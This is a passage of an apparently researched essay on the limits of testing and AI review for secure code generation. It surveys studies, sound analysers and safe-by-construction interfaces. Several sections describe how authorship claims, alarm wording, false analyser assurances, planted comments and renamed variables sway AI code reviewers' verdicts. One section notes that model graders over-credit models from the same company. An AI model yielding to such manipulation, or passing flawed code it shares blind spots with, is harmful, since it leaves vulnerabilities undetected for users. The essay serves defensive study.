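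The list isn't a complete record of the real flaws either. In one application, all 25 runs by the models reported SQL injection in this line, which Snyk's analyser had missed:

```javascript
db.prepare("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id)
```

The code calls `prepare`, but it joins the ID to the command instead of using a `?`, so Snyk now thinks the models were probably right. In another application, all 25 runs falsely reported SQL injection in a function that only prints its query and never sends it to a database.

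An AI reviewer can also miss the same flaws every time. In the largest application, Snyk's analyser reported several path traversal flaws in the code for uploading and deleting attachments. Opus 4.6 at high effort missed all of them in all five runs. On another try, Semgrep's agent might have found the flaws it had missed, but a sixth run of Opus would probably have missed the same ones.

Semgrep and Snyk sell scanners that they present as more predictable than language models, so they benefit from results like these. Both also publish findings that favour the models, and Snyk recommends using scanners and models together.

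### When the surrounding text changes the verdict

Reviewing tools often give the model more than the code, such as the author's name, a description of the change, or the result of an earlier check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied only this surrounding text. They tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, as well as on vulnerable functions in Java and Python.

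In one comparison, the prompt attributed the code either to a principal security engineer formerly at Project Zero, Google's well-known vulnerability research team, or to a newly hired junior developer. In another, the prompt mentioned either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage a missed flaw can do. In a third, the model was told that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.

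The table shows how many more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions, in percentage points, four of the models flagged when they received the more alarming text.

| Model | Junior author instead of senior | Danger of a missed flaw instead of cost of delays | Marked "vulnerable" instead of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | +21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +14 | +28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +20 | +4 |
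| Llama 3.3 | +18 | +35 | +41 |

The task description lowered detection for every model. Most of the drop came from the sentence about delays, which lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request.

Authorship had mixed effects. With Claude, 12 vulnerable functions got a worse verdict with the junior author and 15 with the senior one, so the changes nearly cancelled out and its figure of −1 looks like indifference. An average can hide a reviewer's sensitivity to context, just as Wang and colleagues' averages could hide the effect of rewording a request.

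Shahriar and colleagues also found that the alarming text did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. For every extra percentage point of vulnerable functions the models flagged, they also flagged about one extra percentage point of safe functions.

The explanations also suggest that the models were not reading more carefully. When the prompt named the senior engineer, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had otherwise passed, but it identified the real flaw in only two. (The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have made the models' reasoning worse.)

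However, the models did little or no better than chance in this test. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged functions at random would be right about half of the time, and 49% to 55% of the models' alarms were right. If a model can barely distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones, anything that makes it raise more alarms will affect both groups about equally. The experiment shows that context changes how often a model raises an alarm, but it can't show whether context would also damage the judgement of a reviewer that was good at the task.

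### Following another tool's notes

A more specific kind of context does seem to affect more than readiness. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes from a static analyser they had built. The notes listed the risky operations in a function and the checks that protected them. Liu and Gao used vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ functions from the same dataset as Shahriar and colleagues, and sometimes replaced a true note with a false one about the same operation.

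The false assurances described protections that didn't exist. One note cited line 12 as the check on an index, but line 12 was just `return -1;`. The false alarms reported a check as missing when the fixed code contained it. A model could detect either error by reading the function.

DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of fixed functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. A false alarm directed the model to an operation, where it found the supposedly missing check, whereas a false assurance gave it no reason to inspect the operation.

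Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven more models, and false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points on four of them. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of their tests. Across the seven models, false assurances moved verdicts toward the note's claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. The two kinds of false note should have moved verdicts by similar amounts if they had changed only the models' readiness to raise an alarm.

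Shahriar and colleagues' result may still hold for the vaguer context they tested. "An automated analysis marked this code as safe" contains no specific claim for a model to check, unlike a note about line 12. The effect Liu and Gao found also varied between models. False assurances didn't mislead a DeepSeek model that reasoned before answering, though it flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

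That tendency makes its clean reports less reassuring than its detection rate suggests. Without any notes, it flagged 78% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 36% of the fixed ones. If half the functions were vulnerable and half were fixed, a clean report would lower the chance that a function was vulnerable from 50% to about 38%. These functions are a hard test because the vulnerable and fixed versions may differ by only a line or two, and the model sees neither their callers nor the functions they call.

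Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven claims worked in one trial but failed in a repeat. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The software first prompted the model to check each note against the code, then gave it the notes that had failed the check and prompted it for a verdict. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy when given false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been due to chance.

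### Misleading comments and renamed variables

Comments inside the code seem to have less influence, at least on obvious flaws. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and added comments such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. None of the eight models showed a statistically significant change in detection, and the changes ranged from a fall of 5% to a rise of 4%. Without the added comments, the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found 89% to 96% of the flaws, and the three open models found 53% to 72%.

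Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement with the other studies. Thornton wrote his programs to contain recognisable flaws, all of which ordinary static analysers could detect. Shahriar and colleagues took functions from real projects, and the models' verdicts changed more for flaws that could be found only by following values through the program than for flaws with an obvious pattern. When a model is close to undecided, a small influence can change its verdict.

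Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance, and 100 programs are too few to rule out a small effect. All of his programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have got a perfect score. The same limit applies to his best remedy, giving the model a static analyser's findings as hints. Detection rose to 96.9%, but he had already confirmed that analysers could find all the flaws. The test doesn't show what a reviewer does when the analyser misses a flaw, which Liu and Gao's results suggest is the dangerous case.

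The models missed some flaws regardless of the comments, including those involving complicated authorisation rules and race conditions. In a race condition, an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program acts.

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' explanations with the known causes of 114 real vulnerabilities and found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts were based on wrong reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a C function vulnerable but identified a call to `sprintf` as the cause. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy` a few lines earlier, which the model called "good practice". A developer who followed that report would change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

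Lu and colleagues tested whether the models' correct reasoning depended on superficial features. They changed 100 small test programs without altering their behaviour, for example by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They scored the models from 0 to 100, counting a flaw as found only if the model gave the right cause. The average score fell by 26.7 points after the changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 to 23, while QwQ-32B, a much smaller model that reasons before answering, fell only from 89 to 72.

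Naming the class of flaw in the prompt reduced the average fall to 14.5 points, and Gemini then fell from 96 to 80. So asking a reviewer one specific question makes it less sensitive to such changes but doesn't eliminate the effect. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The rewording problem also applies to AI reviewers. Renaming a variable doesn't change whether extracting an archive can write files outside the intended folder, but it can change whether the model finds the flaw that allows it. A clean report on one version of a program therefore doesn't imply a clean report on an equivalent version, and the reviewer claim covers both.

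### Confirming a finding by running an exploit

A wrong explanation matters less if the reviewer also has to demonstrate the flaw. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues for this method. (SAST, or static application security testing, means checking code with a static analyser.) Codex Security first reads the whole project to work out what the code is supposed to guarantee. It then looks for a way to break that guarantee and, where possible, runs the attack in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

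One of OpenAI's examples is a website that checks a redirect address against a list of approved patterns, then decodes the address and sends the visitor there. A static analyser can report that the address passed through a check, but it is harder to determine whether the check still protects the site after the decoding. Often it doesn't, just as a check for `../` fails if the program decodes the file name again afterward. Codex Security can isolate those few lines and write a small program that runs them on many addresses to test where the visitor ends up.

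A successful attack removes most of the doubt about a finding. If someone runs `unpack` on a crafted archive and a file appears outside the folder, the program has broken the rule, whatever the model wrote about the cause. No attack would have succeeded against the function in Snyk's test that only printed its query, because no input could make it change a database. A specification is still necessary, since an attack that works only for an administrator may be permitted behaviour.

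Running attacks does nothing for the flaws that the reviewer never suspected, because it has no attack to run. It can even add to the misses. Let $d$ be the share of real flaws that the reviewer suspects and $c$ the share of those that it manages to exploit. If it reports only what it has exploited, its miss rate is

$$1 - dc.$$

With $d = 80\%$ and $c = 90\%$, the reviewer misses 28% of the flaws, compared with 20% if it also reported unconfirmed findings. The extra misses are flaws that are hard to trigger in a sandbox, such as a race condition that depends on exact timing or a flaw that appears only when another service is running. A reviewer can list unconfirmed findings separately, but then a person has to check them.

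A failed attack, like a passed test, is weak evidence of safety because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. OpenAI's Codex Security can partly overcome this limit by using Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions and can sometimes prove that none exist. If Z3 proves that no address can pass the check and still lead to a forbidden site, that result covers every address. The proof applies only to the lines of code that the model translated into logic, and only if the translation was correct.

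OpenAI also argues against giving the agent a static analyser's findings at the start. It says the findings could keep the agent looking where the analyser had already looked and could bring in hidden assumptions about which checks work. They would also make it harder to tell what the agent had discovered for itself. The post gives no measurements to support the first two points, but Liu and Gao's experiment supports the second, since false assurances from a tool made several models miss more flaws.

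Snyk's results support using both tools anyway, because each found flaws the other missed. A developer can run them separately and then combine the reports, so that neither influences the other. Even two clean reports would not prove that the program is free of a particular flaw unless the analyser was sound for that flaw.

### Code and instructions in the same text

Context can influence a reviewer partly because a language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. Shahriar and colleagues made each prompt by joining the instructions, the code and a description of the answer format, much like this:

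```python
prompt = instructions + source_code + answer_format
```

SQL injection arises from the same kind of joining. A prepared statement prevents it because the database works out the command's structure while a `?` holds the place of the user's input, so nothing in that input can change that structure.

Language models have no equivalent of the `?`. Developers can put markers around the code and train a model to follow only the instructions outside them. Thornton suggests that this training may be why the strongest models resisted his comments. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples how to treat them. The training makes text in the code less likely to act as an instruction, but it doesn't make that impossible, as a prepared statement does for a value acting as a command. Anyone who can write text that the reviewer reads may therefore be able to influence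 its verdict.

It would also be hard to say exactly what such a boundary should block. A database doesn't need to interpret the user's input, but a reviewer has to interpret the code, and the code is supposed to affect the verdict. Even comments can help. Accurate ones helped the weaker models understand the program, so those models found fewer flaws when Thornton removed comments before the review.

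The author's job title and a sentence about delays are easier to deal with, because neither has any bearing on whether an archive can write outside its folder. If the software leaves them out of the prompt, they can't affect the verdict. An instruction to ignore them works only if the model follows it.

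## What testing on many prompts can establish

A developer could also test the generator itself by giving it thousands of requests, checking every program it writes and counting the vulnerable ones. Even if none are vulnerable, the generator may sometimes write vulnerable code. A short calculation shows how often this could happen.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a program is vulnerable, and let $n$ be the number of programs tested. If the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that all $n$ programs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

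$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean programs the bound is 0.03%, so the generator could still write 300 vulnerable programs in the next million. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean programs. The generator claim requires a rate of zero, and no number of tests can lower the bound that far.

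The calculation also assumes that the check finds every flaw. If it detects only a share $d$ of the vulnerable programs, the bound rises to $3/(nd)$. For a check that detects half of them, the bound after 10,000 clean results is 0.06%. If the check never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 10,000 programs could contain it.

### Counting independent tests

Vallez and colleagues collected 4,675 programs from each model, using 17 tasks, 11 wordings of each task, and 25 programs per wording. Every model produced some vulnerable programs. If one had produced none, the rule of three would seem to give an upper bound of 0.06% on its rate of vulnerable programs. That bound would be far too low, because the rule assumes independent samples and the programs came from only 17 tasks.

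If a generator always writes vulnerable code for 10% of tasks and never for the others, a test on 17 randomly chosen tasks has a $0.9^{17}$, or about 17%, chance of including none of the bad ones. A clean result would therefore be unsurprising. Writing more programs for the same 17 tasks would not change that chance.

The right value of $n$ depends on the question. The bounds in this table come from the exact formula, which gives slightly less than $3/n$ when $n$ is small.

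| Question | Independent trials | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this one wording lead to vulnerable code? | 25 programs | 11% |
| How often would a new task lead to vulnerable code? | 17 tasks | 16% |
| (Wrongly treating every program as independent) | 4,675 programs | 0.06% |

None of the 25 programs that CodeLlama wrote for the "solitary route" request was vulnerable, but the true rate of vulnerable programs for that wording could be as high as 11%. At temperature zero, the 25 programs would be identical, so they would provide even weaker evidence.

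The 16% bound depends on the 17 tasks being a random sample of the tasks that users will set, but they came from a benchmark that invites particular flaws. A clean record on such tasks would be more impressive than one on ordinary tasks, though it would provide no evidence about kinds of flaw that the benchmark leaves out.

To lower the bound for new tasks to 0.03%, a developer would need 10,000 separate tasks, each with a reliable check. Models can easily write 10,000 programs, but preparing that many different tasks and checks is much harder. Even a model that passed all 186 SusVibes tasks would have a bound of 1.6%.

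### The average request and the worst one

A bound of this kind applies only to requests that resemble the ones in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the same warning about software in general, noting that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. A generator that does well on an expert's precise requests may do much worse on a novice's vague ones, as the access-control results of Wang and colleagues showed.

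Random testing is also a poor way to find the worst wording. If one wording in a million always leads to vulnerable code, a test of 10,000 random wordings has a 99% chance of missing it. Most users will never type it either, so the average rate stays low, but the generator claim is still false. A deliberate search, like the one-token changes that Sternfeld and colleagues made, is more likely to find a bad wording. But if it finds none, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the wordings weren't a random sample of what users type.

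The average is also a poor guide to security because attackers can target specific weaknesses. Vallez and colleagues point out that if a common request reliably leads to a vulnerability, an attacker can anticipate the flaw and look for programs that contain it.

Attackers also choose the inputs to a finished program. The original `unpack` function could run for years without trouble, because ordinary archives don't contain an entry called `../../etc/passwd`. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fault that rare hardly affects reliability, but if it is a vulnerability, an attacker who knows which input triggers it can use it immediately.

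### How small rates add up

A low rate per program or per function can still mean that a large application almost certainly has a flaw. If each of $n$ parts has an independent probability $p$ of being flawed, the chance of at least one flaw is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model makes an access-control mistake at 1% of endpoints, and the mistakes are independent, an application with 200 endpoints has an 87% chance of containing at least one. If the mistakes tend to occur together, that chance is lower, but the average is still two mistakes per application.

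To keep the chance of any mistake below 1%, the mistake rate would have to be about one in 20,000 endpoints. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 60,000 independent endpoints without a mistake.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA (1993), uses the same formula, with $n$ as the number of inputs a program receives. The paper considers aircraft software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs per second, the software receives 360,000 inputs per flight, so the failure rate per input must be below about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. A copy that only just met the requirement would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure, and a good estimate needs several.

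Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They started with no opinion about the failure rate and updated it after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability of a further $t$ hours without one is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half. So engineers would have to observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. Nearly the same calculation applies to code generators. If one writes 10,000 clean programs for independent tasks, there is about an even chance that at least one of its next 10,000 will be vulnerable.

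Testing remains limited even when the faults it finds are fixed. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Each repair also requires new tests, as does retraining a code generator, because the new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

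These examples concern extreme requirements, and testing can support more modest ones. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system that receives few inputs in normal use, but that engineers can test quickly, might need only about a year of testing. Code generation is closer to that case, because many copies of a model can work at once. A company that can accept one vulnerable program in 1,000 could test for that rate with 3,000 suitable tasks, though some of its programs could still be vulnerable.

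### Multiplying the error rates of a generator and a reviewer

Adding a reviewer may be a quicker way to reach a very low rate of undetected vulnerabilities, but the benefit depends on which flaws the reviewer misses. In an invented example, a generator writes a vulnerable program for 1% of tasks, and a reviewer misses 1% of vulnerable programs in general. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the generator's mistakes, only one task in 10,000 ends with a vulnerable program and a clean report. The rate could be as high as one in 100 if the reviewer misses exactly the flaws that this generator tends to write.

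Repeated reviews have the same weakness. If a reviewer misses half of all flaws on each pass, and the passes are independent, then five passes miss $0.5^5$, or about 3%. Now suppose that a fifth of the flaws are invisible to the model and that each pass finds half of the others. Five passes miss

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^5 = 22.5\%,$$

and no number of passes can bring the figure below 20%. These numbers are illustrations, but repeated misses do happen, as with the path traversal flaws that Opus 4.6 missed in all five of Snyk's runs.

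Several passes can miss the same flaw even if each has some chance of finding it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others, and the same reasoning applies to reviews. If $m_f$ is the chance that one pass misses flaw $f$, then $k$ passes miss it with probability $m_f^k$, and the overall miss rate is the average of $m_f^k$ over all flaws. Suppose half of the flaws are easy, with $m_f = 0.1$, and half are hard, with $m_f = 0.9$. One pass misses 50% of the flaws on average, but five passes still miss about 30%, almost ten times the 3% given by $0.5^5$.

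### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers hoped for a similar multiplication long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether the versions would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

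Six of the programs never failed, and none failed on more than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, all 37 on inputs where it also made the first version fail.

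Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may more easily catch mistakes that only one programmer makes, so the mistakes that remain are more often shared between programmers. They also caution that their result might not apply to other programs and doesn't make N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

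Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

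The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. This mistake appeared in programs written in Pascal, Python and Rust.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. From the individual failure rates, I calculate that groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173.

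A vote among versions can only help if their outputs differ. If three versions of `unpack` all lack the path check, all three will write the entry `../../etc/passwd` outside the folder, so the vote won't catch the flaw.

### How far the errors of different models coincide

Ron and colleagues used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models, most of them fairly old. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%.

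Changing the style of the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, hardly reduced the overlap. Asking the same model again in different words is therefore a poor substitute for asking a different model. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which matters because many vulnerabilities depend on unusual inputs. But these were ordinary bugs in small programs, so the overlap for vulnerabilities could be larger or smaller.

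Other studies have found shared errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

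It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because two accurate models would then give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But they measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong answer.

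Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. The graders gave less accurate models too much credit, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was stronger when the grader and the graded model came from the same company. An AI reviewer could pass a vulnerable program for the same reason, although this experiment didn't involve code.

Shared errors are a particular problem for majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it is hard to know which model to believe on a legal question. With code, a developer can sometimes confirm a flaw by running an exploit, in which case one reviewer that finds it is enough, even if 14 others miss it. Combining reviewers'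 findings and testing each one therefore makes more sense than taking a vote.

None of these studies measured how often an AI reviewer misses the flaws that a particular generator writes. These joint failures are harder to measure than each model's own errors because they are rarer. Butler and Finelli describe two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they instead failed together once in 10 million hours. A hundred-year test would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of 1,000.

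To get a reliable figure for a generator and a reviewer together, a developer has to test the pair directly and count the vulnerable programs that receive a clean report. Something other than the reviewer has to determine which programs are vulnerable. If no vulnerable program receives a clean report in 10,000 independent tasks, the upper bound on the pair's failure rate is 0.03%, the same as for a generator tested alone.

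## How ordinary software assurance rules out flaws

Ordinary software isn't guaranteed to be free of bugs either. The MIT licence, which covers much open-source code, supplies a program "as is" and without any warranty, and commercial licences usually contain similar terms. Engineers use methods that support narrower claims, and some of these methods can rule out a whole class of flaw. Most of them examine the finished program, so they work whether a person or a language model wrote it.

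### Tests and static analysers

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The exception is a program with few enough possible inputs to try them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers already has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years. A fuzzer, which generates inputs automatically and favours those that reach new parts of the program, tries far more inputs than a person could, but still only a tiny share of those possible.

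A static analyser reads the code instead of running it on inputs. Most of the common ones look for known patterns, such as user input reaching a database command unchecked. To limit false alarms, their makers let them skip cases that are hard to follow, so a clean result means only that no pattern matched. Snyk's analyser, for example, missed a query that called `prepare` but still joined the user's ID to the command.

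Some mistakes have no good automated detector. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, checked how programmers had used two Java security libraries. They tried CryptoGuard, a tool with a reputation for precision, but it failed to detect the relevant mistakes in code for encrypted connections. They found no automated tool for the other library, which lets a program act on a user's Google account. Two researchers had to read every submission by hand.

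### Analysers that cover every execution

One way to build a sound analyser, which never passes a program with the flaw it looks for, is to track the range of values that each variable could have, instead of one value at a time. In this C code, a loop fills an array of ten numbers:

```c
int a[10];
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyser determines that `i` is always between 0 and 9 inside the loop. The array's positions also run from 0 to 9, so no execution can write outside the array. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<`, the range would be 0 to 10, and the analyser would raise an alarm.

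Ranges alone also produce false alarms. Suppose the array has `n` positions, where `n` is between 1 and 10, and the loop runs while `i < n`. The code is safe, but if an analyser stores only a separate range for each variable, those ranges allow `i` to be 9 while `n` is 1. This never happens, but the analyser has to raise an alarm to stay sound. A better analyser also tracks relations between variables, such as "`i` is less than `n`", but this takes more computing time.

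Astrée, an analyser that began at the École normale supérieure in Paris, checks C programs in aircraft and other critical systems for run-time errors, such as division by zero and writing outside an array. In 2003 it proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, had none. The proof covers every execution, provided that sensor inputs stay within the ranges the engineers specified and that the compiler and processor match the analyser's model of them. It doesn't show that the software steers the aircraft correctly.

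Astrée succeeded partly because the flight control software it checked avoids features that are hard to analyse, such as requesting new memory while running. An ordinary web application uses many such features, and a sound analyser would probably overwhelm its developers with false alarms. It is often easier to change how people write the program, so that a simple check is enough.

### Languages that reject memory errors

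In C and C++, a program can write past the end of an array, or keep using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes. Attackers exploit both mistakes to take control of a program. Memory-safe languages prevent them, some by managing memory automatically while the program runs. Rust does much of the work earlier, when the compiler translates the program into a form the machine can run. Its compiler rejects this code:

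```rust
let first;
{
    let names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
    first = &names[0];
}
println!("{first}");
```

The list `names` exists only between the inner braces. By the last line, the program has released the list's memory, so `first` would refer to something that is no longer there. A C++ compiler will generally accept the equivalent program, which might print "Ada", crash, or print whatever another part of the program has since stored there. Rust also checks array positions as the program runs and stops the program if one is out of range. An attacker might still be able to crash the program this way, but not to overwrite neighbouring memory.

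Google now writes much of Android's new low-level code in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust by then, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, whereas Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million.

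One flaw isn't much to base a rate on. If such flaws turn up independently, finding one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number as high as 4.7. That would be just under one per million lines, still about a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++. The C and C++ code is also older, which is a bigger problem for the comparison because people have had much longer to find its flaws. The Rust code may well contain undiscovered flaws, but it would need about 5,000 to match the C and C++ rate.

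Moving to Rust didn't slow Google's programmers down either. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. The projects that moved to Rust may have differed in other ways, so the language may not account for all of the difference.

### Interfaces that accept only safe code

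Other classes of flaw don't need a new language. Prepared statements prevent SQL injection if programmers remember to use them properly, and a project can make them compulsory. Since version 3.11, Python has had a type called `LiteralString`, for text that comes from the program's own source code and not from a user:

```python
from typing import LiteralString

def run_query(sql: LiteralString, values: tuple):
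    return db.execute(sql, values)

def delete_todo(todo_id: str):
    run_query("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = ?", (todo_id,))    # accepted
    run_query("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + todo_id, ())   # rejected
```

The second call contains the same mistake as the query that Snyk's analyser missed. A type checker that supports `LiteralString` rejects it because joining ordinary text to a literal gives ordinary text, which `run_query` doesn't accept. The checker doesn't need to recognise the call as SQL injection or work out where `todo_id` came from. Python itself ignores these types when it runs a program, so the project has to run the type checker before every release and block any release that fails the check.

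Templates that escape by default, as in the safe Flask programs, do something similar for cross-site scripting. But the escaping must suit where the text appears. Suppose a template contains `<a href="{{ link }}">` and a user supplies `javascript:alert(1)` as the link. Ordinary HTML escaping leaves this unchanged because it contains none of the characters that escaping replaces. Clicking the link then runs the attacker's code. Go's standard template library treats a value differently depending on whether it will appear in text, a link or a script, and replaces this link with a harmless placeholder.

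Path traversal has a remedy of this kind too. In 2025, Go added a type called `os.Root`, which represents a folder and allows file operations only inside it. If a program opens `/srv/uploads` as a root and tries to create `../../etc/passwd` through it, Go returns an error. It does the same if the program tries to follow a symbolic link that leads outside the folder. A programmer who uses `os.Root` doesn't have to write the path check and so can't get it wrong.

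A program can still call the ordinary `os.Create`, which accepts any path, so the project also needs a build rule that rejects calls to it everywhere except in a few reviewed files. This is a practical version of the toy rule that let programs write files only through one proven function. Agents seem to benefit from such defaults, as they did from FastAPI's in Ong and Vikati's experiment.

How reliably a build rule works depends on the language. A rule that searches Python code for `os.system`, a function that runs shell commands, will miss `getattr(os, "sys" + "tem")`, which refers to the same function without containing its name. A guarantee has to cover such code, even though a model is unlikely to write it by accident. The operating system can close this gap by blocking the process from running other programs, however the call is written.

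### Why the wording of the request stops mattering

Suppose a project releases a program only if it passes a check, and let $C(P)$ mean that program $P$ passes. If the check is sound for some flaw, then

$$\text{for all } P, \ \text{if } C(P) \text{ then } P \text{ does not have the flaw.}$$

The request $x$ doesn't appear in this statement. Whether the user wrote "otherwise" or "otherwiseV", and whatever a long conversation or a stored preference added to the prompt, every program that the project releases is free of that flaw. What the request does affect is the chance that a draft passes:

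$$a(x) = \sum_{P:\ C(P)} p(P \mid x).$$

If the Flask project had accepted only programs that escape their templates, the "single route" wording would have produced 25 rejected drafts instead of 25 vulnerable programs. The user would have been annoyed, but the site's visitors would have been safe. If each new draft has an independent chance $a(x)$ of passing, the model needs $1/a(x)$ drafts on average, so a wording that passes 5% of the time costs 20 drafts instead of one or two. (At temperature zero the model would write the same rejected draft for ever, unless the software added the error message to the prompt.)

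Sending an ordinary analyser's warnings back to the model doesn't remove the flaws that the analyser misses. A sound check misses none, so it rejects any draft that still has a flaw after the last round of repairs, and the user gets no program instead of an unsafe one.

This satisfies the generator claim for one class of flaw at a time, if "generator" means the model and the check together.

### Escape hatches, old code and access rules

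Nearly all of these systems let programmers bypass the rule, because some legitimate programs need to do what it forbids. Jinja2 has a filter called `safe` that turns escaping off for one value, and a Python programmer can suppress a type checker's errors with a comment. In Rust, a block marked `unsafe` lets the programmer do things that the compiler can't check, such as communicating directly with hardware.

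The one memory-safety flaw Google reported in Android's Rust code was in an `unsafe` part of CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely. According to Vander Stoep, Android's memory allocator, Scudo, made it impossible to exploit. Scudo puts inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, so an overflow crashes the program instead of silently changing other data.

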